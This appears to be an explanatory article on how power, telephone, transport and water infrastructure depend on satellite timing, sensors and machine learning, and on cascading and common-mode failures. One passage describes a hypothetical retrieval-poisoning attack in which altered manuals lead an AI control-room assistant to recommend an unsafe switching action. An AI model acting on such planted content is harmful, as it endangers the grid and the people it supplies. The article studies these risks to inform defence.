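# AI-dependent critical infrastructure and cascading failure when satellites or sensors are compromised

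## What infrastructure takes from satellites, sensors and machine learning

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as electricity, water, transport and communications, whose loss would endanger the public or the economy. These systems run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate pumps, valves, breakers and other physical equipment. The controllers need outside information, such as the exact time, a vehicle's position or a reading from a distant sensor. Much of it arrives by satellite or over a data network. Operators increasingly process it with learned components, which are software trained on data instead of programmed with written rules.

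When a satellite signal is lost or a sensor gives a false reading, the failure may affect only the equipment that relies on it, or it may spread to other equipment and sectors. Most large disruptions on record involved conventional automation without machine learning, so there is less evidence about machine learning than about satellites and control systems.

### How a receiver finds position and time

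Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are satellite constellations such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a repeating code along with data about its orbit. UNAVCO's *Decoding the GPS Signal*, a teaching page from a geoscience consortium, explains that the receiver stores a copy of every satellite's code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming signal. The size of the shift is the signal's travel time. A shift of 70 milliseconds, multiplied by the speed of light, puts the satellite about 21,000 km away.

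One such distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite, and three spheres are enough to fix a point on the Earth. The difficulty is the receiver's own clock, usually a cheap quartz part. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second would make every distance wrong by 300 km. Receivers get round this by treating the clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite,

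measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

and the clock error is the same in every equation. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for latitude, longitude, height and clock error. Position and exact time therefore come out of the same calculation. An electricity substation never moves, and for its owner the time is the only reason to install a receiver.

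GNSS is widely used in large part because it is cheap. A receiver costing tens of pounds can do the work of an atomic clock costing tens of thousands, as the UK Government Office for Science noted in *Satellite-derived Time and Position* (2018), an expert review of the country's dependence on GNSS. Current British government guidance, *Positioning, Navigation and Timing overview*, describes the country as almost completely reliant on GNSS for positioning, navigation and timing, with GPS the main source.

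### Weak signals, jamming and spoofing

GPS signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a set of slides on the website of the United Nations space office (UNOOSA), calculates that a 50-watt satellite transmitter delivers about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ watts per square metre when its power is spread over 38% of the Earth's surface. A small antenna collects roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, and the guaranteed minimum for civilian GPS users is one-eleventh of that.

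Everything at room temperature also gives off radio noise. Across the roughly two megahertz that the civilian code occupies, this noise amounts to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, more than fifty times the specified signal power. A receiver can still find the signal because it has a copy of the code. It compares what it receives with that copy and adds up the results over all 1,023 bits, so the signal accumulates and the noise largely cancels.

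Satellite navigation signals are weak, so a nearby jammer needs little power to add enough noise that a receiver loses them. According to UNOOSA's *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, the signal from an ordinary phone mast one kilometre away is around a billion times as strong as a navigation satellite's. Adding more constellations gives limited protection because they all transmit in a fairly narrow part of the radio spectrum. The Government Office for Science found pocket-sized jammers on open sale that covered every major GNSS frequency. From 2013 to 2017, two British sensors, one on a roof in the City of London and one beside a motorway near an airport, each recorded between four and five interference events a day, probably caused by vehicles carrying jammers.

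Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals so that the receiver reports a false position or time. The format of civilian signals is public because manufacturers need it to build receivers, and anyone with a cheap programmable radio can use the same documents to imitate the signals. A cruder, related attack is to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them. A receiver that locks onto the copy reports the position of the rebroadcaster's antenna and a delayed time.

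### Four kinds of input

Infrastructure takes time, position, a communications link and measurements from outside. The table gives one use of each in four sectors. The Government Office for Science describes most of the uses of time and position, and AviationPros' *Avionics Technology Global Positioning System* lists traffic signals among the devices that use satellite time. The remaining entries describe ordinary engineering practice.

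| Input | Electricity | Telephony | Transport | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Instruments stamp readings of voltage and current to a microsecond or better | Base stations stay on frequency and pass calls between them | Traffic signals keep in step | Pump and valve logs carry matching timestamps |
| Position | Repair crews find a fault | Phones give an emergency caller's location | Ships, aircraft and lorries navigate | Receivers on a dam track small movements of the structure |
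| Communications link | Substations send readings and receive switching commands | A satellite connects a remote mast to the network | Vehicles report their location to a fleet manager | An unstaffed pumping station reports to its control room |
| Measurements | Sensors report voltage, current and frequency | Phones report signal strength, which helps decide when a call changes mast | Track sensors detect a train on a stretch of line | A level sensor in a tank starts and stops pumps |

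A navigation satellite directly supplies only position and time, but communications and sensor readings often depend on it too. A phone network that carries readings from a pumping station may need satellite time, and voltage readings taken 200 km apart are of little use for comparison unless they have accurate timestamps.

Owners do not always know that their systems depend on satellite timing. Some internet time services that look independent take their time from GNSS receivers. *An essay on PNT Situational Awareness* (RNT Foundation, 2025) cites a British government finding that many operators of critical infrastructure did not know they relied on GPS for timing. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS and so has an interest in the point, but the Government Office for Science had independently reached much the same conclusion.

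### From a weather satellite to a power station

Electricity is a good example of how a measurement leads to an action. A weather satellite first measures radiation from the atmosphere at various wavelengths. Conventional software at a weather service then checks these readings and combines them with observations from balloons, aircraft and ground stations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

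A forecasting model then calculates how the atmosphere will change. The model can solve the equations of physics, or it can be a neural network trained on decades of past weather. False observations could in principle mislead either kind. Next, a manufacturer's power curve or a machine-learning model fitted to each wind farm's history converts the forecast wind speed into expected power output.

An error in forecast wind speed grows when the forecast is converted to power output, because the power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed. Over the range in which a turbine's output follows the wind, a wind speed forecast that is 10% too high overstates the output by about a third. A grid operator expecting 1,000 megawatts would get roughly 750.

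Scheduling software uses forecasts of wind output and demand to calculate which power stations should run, at what level and at what cost. It normally does this by conventional optimisation, with explicit limits on lines and generators. Machine learning has begun to supplement this process. *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, covers learned methods that predict which limits will not affect the schedule, so that the optimiser can leave them out and finish sooner. Control-room staff review the schedule and can change it.

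If wind farms deliver 250 megawatts less than forecast, the grid's frequency starts to fall. Governors on generators respond within seconds, followed by reserve plant. This response needs neither machine learning nor weather satellites. Forecasting errors of this size are routine, and operators hold reserves for them. An error is harder to handle if it exceeds the reserve, or if it hits neighbouring grids on the same day because they all bought the same forecast.

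### Three roles for machine learning

The learned components in the chain above mostly forecast quantities such as tomorrow's demand. A learned component can also advise an operator, by proposing an action that the operator accepts or rejects, or control equipment directly, without a person in between. The boundaries between these roles are not firm. When a forecast goes straight into scheduling software and staff approve the result without looking at the inputs, the forecast has more influence over operations than the word "forecast" suggests.

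Forecasting appears to be the most common role, at least in electricity. In a consultancy survey reported in L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities used AI to forecast demand. In the same survey, 53% used tools for monitoring equipment and predicting maintenance. This is the nearest figure for the advisory role, since these tools mostly tell staff what to inspect. KPMG's *Future of Power* (2026) also ranks load forecasting first, but its respondents were saying where AI could help most, not where they already used it.

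AI seems to control infrastructure directly only rarely. The analyst firm Verdantix, in *Market Insight*, reports faster adoption in forecasting and planning but only limited use in real-time autonomous control, because of security, regulation and operational risk. Working grids are much more conservative than the research literature, which shows what researchers are attempting. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) counted 792 publications on one family of learned methods for power systems, 356 of them from 2025. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) includes optimal control among the applications of AI models in power grids. The French transmission operator RTE has sponsored a competition, described in *Large-scale Grid Optimization*, to train software agents that could assist control-room staff or even replace some of their decisions.

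All these numbers should be treated with caution. Consultancies sell advice on AI, and their surveys rarely define the term precisely. The trade magazine T&D World reported in *Deloitte*, an article on that consultancy's survey, that every responding utility was piloting or deploying "traditional AI", a result that doesn't distinguish small trials from systems in daily use. Surveys also miss some use. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and infrastructure security by Australia's national science agency, discusses "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval or documentation, for instance to write code or diagnose a fault. There seems to be no reliable count of any of the three roles for telephone networks, transport or water.

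### Lost or false, cascading or common-mode

An input can fail by disappearing or by being wrong. A lost input is usually easier to handle, since a controller can detect the loss and enter a fallback state, such as stopping or holding its last setting. A clock that loses its satellite reference can go into holdover, the period in which it still keeps time accurately enough by itself. When an input is false, the equipment keeps running as normal and acts on the wrong value. Engineers measure this danger as integrity risk, the probability that an error exceeds the acceptable level without setting off an alarm.

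Jamming, like spoofing, can make satellite navigation receivers report false positions, not just lose the signal. In tests at Britain's defence laboratory, described by the Government Office for Science, only a few receivers stopped cleanly and gave a warning when jammed, while many others gave wrong positions. In a 2009 trial aboard the ship *Galatea*, a jammer with less than a thousandth of a mobile phone's power produced false positions on the electronic charts. The autopilot, which was ordinary automation working as designed, used the bad data and steered the ship off course.

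In a cascading failure, one failed part causes the next to fail. For example, if two parallel power lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 70, a trip on one leaves the other with 140, and it trips too. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail from a shared cause, and none of them brings down another. On 26 January 2016, an erroneous data upload to GPS satellites put the broadcast time out by 13.7 microseconds for several hours. The error knocked out digital radio service in the UK, disrupted digital television in Spain, and caused problems with public-safety communications in the United States. The equipment involved was conventional, and machine learning does not appear in the account of what went wrong.

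Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction and warn that "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade". The remedies also differ. Spare capacity on the second power line would have stopped the cascade. In January 2016, a second GPS receiver would have been useless because it would have received the same wrong time, so the backup for such a failure has to be a clock that does not rely on GPS.

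A timing error that begins as a common-mode failure could go on to cascade, because power grids use satellite time to locate faults, telephone networks need power, and repair crews need telephones. The UK National Risk Register includes a similar planning scenario, *Loss of Positioning, Navigation and Timing (PNT) services*. It assumes serious disruption to transport, communications, finance, energy and emergency services within a few hours, after which these sectors would revert to older technologies. People who study infrastructure disagree about whether to stress the disruption or the return to older technologies.

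### Four views

Thapa and colleagues supply much of the argument for the view that shared dependence on the same satellites, software and AI suppliers makes widespread failures likely. The opposing view is that infrastructure mostly fails locally and recovers, because operators have backup clocks, spare capacity and manual procedures. A third view is that machine learning can safely run equipment within engineered limits if a simple, verified monitor can hand control to a safe backup. More cautious writers want machine learning only to advise, with a person or a conventional controller making every decision that moves equipment.

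## The case that shared dependence makes wide failures likely

Those who expect wide failures argue that operators who depend on one another and on the same suppliers risk both cascades and common-mode failures. Network scientists have described mathematically how faults spread between networks, and reliability engineers have calculated how a shared cause can disable equipment and its backups together. Campaigners for alternatives to GPS apply the argument to satellite timing signals, and Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, extend it to AI.

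### One-way and mutual dependence

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which defines an interdependency as a relationship between two infrastructures in which the state of each influences, or is correlated with, the state of the other. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) explains the four usual classes. A water pump has a physical dependency on the grid because it needs electricity. A substation that receives switching commands over a telephone network has a cyber dependency because it needs data. Geographic dependencies come from location, as when one flood reaches a power cable and a water main under the same bridge. Logical dependencies work through management decisions and markets, as when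 trouble at one company raises prices and another company cuts its output.

Satellite time is a one-way cyber dependency, because a telephone network needs GPS but GPS does not need that network. Rinaldi and his co-authors cited a similar case, the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite. According to the National Academies, the failure disrupted pagers, bank machines and broadcasting across North America.

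Electricity and telephony depend on each other. *6G Resilience* (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, describes this dependency for power grids that use renewable energy. Whether mutual dependency is common is open to dispute, and the *Interdependency* entry in CIPedia, an online glossary of infrastructure protection, includes the remark that it "seldom occurs".

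The editor of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for GPS backups, quoted a description of interdependencies as "a risk multiplier" in *Cascading and Escalating Failures* (2017). The editor also worried that too much attention to complexity would make policymakers think nobody could know the consequences.

*Infrastructure Interdependencies Create Risk* (Keen, 2026) argues that American regulators treat water, energy, transport and communications as separate utilities, although all of them share dependencies that no single operator controls. These include satellite timing, data feeds from other companies and automated decisions that assume continuous service. Ronald Keen, a former US Department of Homeland Security official who now works at the Aerospace Corporation, complains that nobody measures how a disruption spreads through these dependencies, or how long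 its effects last once spare capacity runs out. He offers no measurements of his own. The foundation republished his essay in 2026 and added an appeal for readers to lobby for GPS backups.

### How a single network breaks up

Network scientists have tried to calculate what Keen says nobody measures, at least for simplified networks. They represent a power grid or telephone system as a set of nodes joined by links. A node works only while it has a path to the main body of the network, here called the core. Suppose random damage leaves a share p of the nodes standing. The scientists want to find the share P of the original nodes that still belongs to the core.

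The simplest case is a random network, in which links fall between nodes by chance and each node has k links on average. Any neighbour of a node belongs to the core with probability P, so a node has kP neighbours in the core on average. In a random network this number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having no such neighbour is e^(−kP). A node belongs to the core if it escaped the damage and has at least one neighbour there. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

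P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

When P is very small, the bracket is about kP, and the right-hand side is about pkP. A core can then exist only if pk is greater than 1, so the network breaks up at p = 1/k. A network with four links per node has a threshold of 0.25, so it keeps a core until three-quarters of its nodes are gone. The core shrinks gradually, to about 9% of the original nodes when 30% remain and about 2% when 26% remain.

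### How two dependent networks collapse

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, asked what happens when two networks depend on each other. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2010 and became the best-known mathematical argument that shared dependence makes wide failures likely. Their example is a power grid and the communications network that controls it. Each power station needs one particular computer, which draws its electricity from that station. If either fails, the other fails too. Both networks have the same number of nodes, but the links within each network are arranged independently of those in the other.

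Damage to one network then causes successive rounds of failure in both. If two networks have four links per node and 40% of the power stations fail at random, their partner computers fail as well, leaving 60% of each network. Some of the remaining power stations are cut off from the core of the grid, which reduces the working share to 53%. In a single network, the failures would stop there. In the coupled pair, the computers that relied on the cut-off stations also fail, which breaks up the communications network and leaves about 43% of it working. The next two rounds leave 39% and 36%, and the process continues until neither network has a core.

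The end point follows from the same reasoning as before. A power station and its computer both keep working if they escaped the original damage, the station has a neighbour in the surviving core of the grid, and the computer has a neighbour in the surviving core of the communications network. Because the links of the two networks are independent, the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The square changes how the system fails. When P is very small, the right-hand side is now about pk²P², which is much smaller than P. A tiny core cannot sustain itself, so the pair has either a fairly large core or none.

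To find the smallest core that can survive, let x = kP and rearrange the equation:

pk = x / (1 − e^(−x))²

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554 at x = 1.2564, where e^x = 1 + 2x. If pk is below 2.4554, no core of any size satisfies the equation, so the pair collapses at p = 2.4554/k. Just before the collapse, the core contains 1.2564/k of the nodes. With four links per node, the threshold is 0.61 and the core drops from about 31% of the nodes to nothing.

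Solving both equations for k = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes left after the initial damage | Core of a single network | Core of a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

At 62% the coupled pair still has a substantial core, but losing one more node in every hundred destroys it. An operator who watched only the size of the core would have little warning. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, also describes how an isolated network breaks up gradually while interdependent ones collapse abruptly. Networks with fewer links are more fragile. With three links per node, the coupled pair collapses after losing 18% of its nodes.

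Buldyrev and colleagues checked the theory by simulating networks of 128,000 nodes, and the results matched it closely. Very near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so the same average amount of damage left a working core in some runs and broke up both networks completely in others.

They also found that hubs, which are nodes with a great many links, protect a single network but weaken a coupled pair. Many real networks have a few hubs, and random damage rarely removes enough of them to break such a network apart. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner, and it fails when that partner is cut off. For a given average number of links, a network with large hubs must also have more nodes with very few links. In one example with hubs and about 3.6 links per node, the coupled pair collapsed at p = 0.75, compared with 0.69 from the formula for random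 networks with the same average.

The calculation leaves out overload, which can make matters worse. Dobson stresses in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* that each failure in a cascade weakens the system and makes the next one more likely. Suppose five power lines can carry 100 megawatts each and are carrying 70. If one trips, the other four carry 87.5 each and hold. If a second trips, the remaining three would have to carry about 117 each, so they trip too.

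However, few real power stations depend entirely on one computer, and critics of network models emphasize such simplifications. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends the analysis to networks in which only some nodes depend on a partner. The model of Buldyrev and colleagues shows that mutual dependence can turn gradual decline into sudden collapse, but it does not give the threshold for any actual country's grid and telephone system.

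### Why backups fail together

Even in the model, starting a collapse in a network with four links per node requires removing 39% of the nodes. If each node in a 1,000-node network is independently out of service one day in a thousand, one node is down on an average day, and the chance of losing 390 on the same day is practically zero. The argument for wide failures therefore needs a shared cause as well as mutual dependence. A false satellite time that reaches every receiver could be such a cause if enough of the receivers had no other clock.

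Safety engineers have studied failures with shared causes for decades because they undermine the usual remedy for unreliable equipment, which is installing duplicates. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, divides such failures into a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to the same cause. In the GPS timing error of January 2016, the cause was a faulty upload to the satellites, and the coupling factor was that many receivers got the time from GPS.

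A short calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose a controller has two timing channels, each of which fails on demand with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both becomes

(0.95 × 0.001)² + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051

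or about 51 in a million. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause. The second channel still helps, since a single channel would fail 1,000 times in a million, but the pair is about fifty times less reliable than the independent calculation suggests.

Adding a third identical channel barely changes the result. If its failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be one in a billion. With 5% of failures shared by all the channels, it is still about 50 in a million. An operator would gain far more by cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 0.1%, which would lower the risk of losing both channels in a two-channel system to about two in a million.

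Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, use it to calibrate 31 models of how components fail, including models in which one shock disables several at once. They also point out that a count of failed components can mislead an operator, because two systems with the same number of failures may last for very different lengths of time, depending on which components failed.

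The 5% in the calculation is an illustration, and the true figure is usually hard to find. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together. Because of this uncertainty, the calculation can't show that wide failures are common, and an operator can't show that they are rare by multiplying two small probabilities.

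The standard remedy is diversity, which means backups that work in different ways. According to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), another nuclear study, diversity reduces shared failures but never eliminates them. In satellite timing, for example, a Galileo receiver can back up a GPS receiver against an error in the GPS signal, but one jammer can block both. A local atomic clock can keep time during jamming, but it stays accurate enough only for a limited period without the satellite signal.

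### What AI may add

In a survey of AI in critical infrastructure published in August 2026, Thapa and colleagues focus mainly on what they call frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose systems such as language models and agents that use software tools. They argue that these systems could spread failures through shared models and data, faster decisions, and protective systems that make a disturbance worse.

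Shared models create the same problem as shared satellites. If several electricity and water companies use one supplier's model, a faulty or malicious update could reach all of them at once, even if they have no cables, pipes or business relationships in common. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that dependence on shared models could make failures correlated. One company could not safely use the model to check another's results, because both copies would probably make the same mistake.

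Operators may find it hard to discover how much they share, because two products with different names may run on the same underlying model. An inventory of each system's models, data sources and software libraries would help, but Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for producing one immature.

Shared data can connect systems that engineers have kept physically separate. Thapa and colleagues outline a sequence in which an attacker corrupts the input to a demand forecast, the forecast leads to a bad generation schedule, and protective relays then disconnect equipment across several systems. This is possible in principle, but the error would have to get past the checks on the forecast, exceed the available reserves and push equipment far enough to trigger the relays. The sequence could stop at any of these steps, and the survey gives no probability for any of them.

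The longest example given by Thapa and colleagues is hypothetical. An AI assistant in the control room of an electricity transmission company looks up manuals, incident reports and notes on the layout of the grid. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with normal procedure. An operator who is short of time accepts the recommendation, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other software then reuses the false information, and staff take longer to find the fault. The assistant never controls any equipment, so the example also challenges the idea that advisory systems are harmless.

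Automated decisions may also leave less time to stop an error. Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures that spread over hours, giving staff time to respond, with failures that spread through software at the speed of automation. This contrast applies less well to electricity, where conventional relays already disconnect lines in a fraction of a second, than to decisions that people now make slowly, such as revising a generation schedule or rerouting water. If software made and exchanged those decisions every few seconds, an error could affect several organisations before anyone had looked at it.

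Speed can also help during a failure. Alves and colleagues want future mobile networks to use AI to predict faults and recover from them without waiting for staff. They also want "verifiable behaviour", local operation when outside connections fail, and more than one source of timing.

Protective systems can amplify a disturbance when several respond to it without coordinating. Suppose the voltage on part of a grid is 2% too low, and three automatic controllers each raise it by 2%. The voltage ends up 4% too high. If each controller then lowers it by 4%, it falls to 8% too low, and the error doubles with every round. Conventional controllers can produce the same effect, and engineers adjust their settings to prevent it. This is harder with learned controllers, because no written rule specifies how each one will respond to the others. Thapa and colleagues add that an attacker could look for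 inputs near the point where a learned protective system changes its decision, and use them to trigger an unnecessary response.

There is much less evidence for these four mechanisms than for shared dependence in general. Thapa and colleagues searched academic databases, conference papers, government reports and industry publications, mostly from January 2015 to January 2026. They screened 250 sources and kept 226. They sorted the material using fifty questions, ten for each of five themes, and a source could count towards more than one theme.

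Of the 226 sources, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attackers and defenders, and only 23 concerned how failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and say this is because AI-related failures that cross sectors are hard to observe. They also warn that the number of sources does not measure how often incidents happen. The works they cite for the four mechanisms appear to be mostly reviews, threat models and modelling studies, with no report of an actual cascade caused by AI.

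The survey's keyword search concentrated on language models, agents and other frontier systems. It therefore provides less information about the narrower forecasting models that grid operators already use, and about the risk that neighbouring grids rely on the same flawed forecast.

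## The case that infrastructure fails locally and recovers

Most of the case against wide collapse comes from power engineers and economists. The engineers object that abstract network models, such as the one by Buldyrev and colleagues, leave out the physics of electricity and the batteries that keep control systems running. Economists who have estimated the cost of losing satellite navigation expect delay and inefficiency in most sectors more than a complete stop. Supporters of this view also claim that automation prevents more failures than it causes.

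### Electricity does not spread like a contagion

In many simple network models, a failed node passes its load to its immediate neighbours. Electric current behaves differently. It divides among all the available routes at once, and more of it takes the routes with lower reactance, which is a line's opposition to alternating current. Engineers often use a simplified equation:

power on a line = (θ₁ − θ₂) / X

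Here X is the line's reactance, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends. The voltage angle is how far the alternating voltage at that end has advanced through its cycle.

Suppose a power station sends 300 megawatts to a city over three routes with reactances of 1, 2 and 2. The difference in voltage angle is the same across all three, so they carry 150, 75 and 75 megawatts. If the first route fails, the other two carry 150 each, even if they run hundreds of kilometres from the fault. The city keeps its supply if each remaining route can carry 200 megawatts. If each can carry only 120, both trip and the city loses power. A map of the connections would show the same initial damage in both cases, with one route lost and the city still connected.

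Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well maps of a grid's connections predict blackouts. They used planning data for 40 control areas in the grid of eastern North America, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard test grid of 300 nodes. They removed up to ten nodes, either at random or by targeting those with the most links, the most power flow or some other feature. For each case they calculated the connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. They then simulated the power flows, tripped overloaded lines and added up the demand that was no longer supplied.

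Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. Across all the simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. The correlation was 0.21 for random failures.

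These results give good reason to distrust exact collapse thresholds from abstract models, but they don't show that real grids are safer. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% led to very large blackouts. Ten nodes are at most 3% of any of the control areas, so losing 20% of demand after ten random failures is not a local fault.

### When coupling makes a grid stronger

A power grid can keep running when its control centre loses data. If a substation's communications fail, operators can no longer monitor or control it, but its lines keep carrying power. Generators respond to the frequency they measure locally, as do the relays that disconnect customers when it falls too far.

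In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues built these features into a simulation of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. Hines was a co-author, so the paper does not independently confirm the earlier study. The team made a communications network by copying the grid's layout and rerouting 10% of the links at random, then connected a chosen share of the nodes in one network to their counterparts in the other.

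A control centre collected readings once every simulated minute from the nodes it could reach. It calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloaded lines, then sent out instructions. Each trial began with the random failure of 5% of the nodes, or about 119. The team ran 1,000 trials for each setting and counted how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand.

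The effect of coupling depended on what happened when one network failed:

- **Ideal design:** Communications keep working on batteries during a power failure. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- **Intermediate design:** A communications node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power. If half the demand is gone, the node has a 50% chance of failing. More coupling again made the grid more robust.
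- **Vulnerable design:** The failure of a communications node also shuts down generation and demand at its substation. More coupling made the grid less robust.

Korkali and colleagues also ran the Buldyrev model on the same networks, and coupling always did harm in that model. When they repeated the comparison on four artificial layouts, full coupling helped all four under the intermediate design and harmed all four under the Buldyrev model.

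Real control networks resemble the first two designs more than the third. According to Korkali and colleagues, nearly all substation communication units have batteries, and operators run them over private networks instead of the public internet. Communications failures reportedly slowed the restoration of power in the Italian blackout of September 2003, but Korkali and colleagues point out that prolonging a blackout is different from making it spread further.

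This result has two important limits. The simulated control centre sometimes loses readings but never receives false ones, so the study offers little evidence about spoofing or corrupted measurements. Before communications were added, the physical model also made the Polish grid look much more fragile than a simple contagion model did.

Other theoretical work supports the conditional conclusion. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* reports that coupling strengthens a power grid if stations can survive the failure of their control units, and otherwise weakens it. Liu, Li and Jia (2016), in *Cascading failures in coupled networks*, object that most models make a node fail as soon as its partner does, although many real nodes can sustain themselves. In their model, the surviving partner loses each link with probability 1 − α. If α is 0.75, a node with four links keeps three on average.

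Connections between two power grids can also help, because one grid can absorb the other's excess load. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a moderate number of connections reduced the chance of a large cascade in one grid by 70%. Too many connections raised the risk again, partly because they let in cascades from the neighbouring grid.

### Reduced operation and total failure

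Two simulation studies from 2026, which share an author, model equipment as fully working, working at a reduced level or failed. Both use a standard test grid of 118 power nodes with communications equipment attached.

Roy and Hylviu (2026), in *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power—Communication Networks*, disabled between one and four of a system's 446 components and followed the effects for ten steps. They measured severity as the average loss of operation, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Mean severity was 0.0068 after one initial failure and 0.0275 after four, equivalent to losing about 3 and 12 components. Damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of initial failures and, on average, showed no sign of runaway collapse. However, four components are less than 1% of the system, and a satellite timing fault could affect hundreds at once.

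The same study adds to the evidence against relying on network maps. Rankings of the most critical components based only on network layout correlated with the simulator's ranking at 0.599 to 0.689. A machine-learning model trained on the simulator's results reached 0.838 and ran about 158 times faster than the simulator. However, it made a serious mistake, ranking a measuring device 247th when the simulator ranked it fourth. Roy and Hylviu recommend using the learned model for screening and the simulator for checking.

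*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) based its starting conditions on American outage records from 2015 to 2023. It grouped outage-prone counties into 21 regions and used each region's records to set how many power nodes were hit, up to ten, and how badly. In the high-impact scenarios, communications components failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power nodes.

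The distinction between reduced operation and failure strongly affected the results. The Eastern Seaboard scenario mostly produced reduced operation, while the Gulf Coast scenario produced more complete failures. This is partly because of the starting rule, which put affected nodes into reduced operation if a region's average outage severity was below 70% of the highest region's, and into total failure otherwise. The Eastern Seaboard scored 61% and the Gulf Coast 81%. Ganbold and colleagues leave restoration times to future work and caution that the results do not predict what would happen to any particular utility.

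### What an outage would cost

Economic studies give some idea of how much would stop working if satellite navigation disappeared. O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that a 30-day loss of GPS and all similar constellations would cost the United States about $30 billion (range $16 billion to $35 billion). Their study, for the research institute RTI International, drew on nearly 200 experts. The widely quoted figure of $1 billion a day is the average over the 30 days.

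Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, estimated that a disruption would cost the UK £1.42 billion if it lasted 24 hours and £7.64 billion if it lasted seven days. Their consultancy, London Economics, wrote the report for the UK Space Agency in 2021, two years before publication.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | 30 days | 24 hours or 7 days |
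| Total loss | $30.3 billion, or $45.4 billion in the planting season | £1.42 billion or £7.64 billion |
| Average loss per day | $1.0 billion | £1.42 billion or £1.09 billion |
| Largest losses | Shipping and ports, telecommunications | Emergency services, road transport |
| Mobile phone networks | $9.8 billion for telecommunications as a whole | No loss |
| Electricity | $0.28 billion | No monetary estimate |

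The American economy is about seven times the size of the British one, yet the two daily losses are similar, largely because the studies count different things. Emergency services account for 46% of the British seven-day loss, mainly because call handlers would struggle to locate callers and dispatchers would lose track of vehicles. The American study focuses on the private sector and has no separate entry for emergency services.

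The length of the outage matters most for telephone networks. Flytkjær and Sabri assumed that these networks could manage for seven days without satellite time, partly because an earlier study had judged them resilient for five. In a 30-day outage, backup clocks drift, and telecommunications make up nearly a third of the estimated American loss.

The studies also make different assumptions about substitutes. British drivers would lose time to congestion, but the estimated loss for road navigation was 16% lower than in 2017 because more drivers used smartphones, which can also get their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts. Automatic port cranes had no alternative and would shut down. In the United States, GPS had given shipping little benefit over earlier methods, but shipping would lose over $10 billion in an outage because the government had switched off Loran, an older radio navigation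 system.

Neither daily average describes recovery well, because losses can fall as people find other ways to work or rise as clocks drift and backlogs grow. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge that the first day would differ from the tenth or thirtieth, and call their total a rough order of magnitude.

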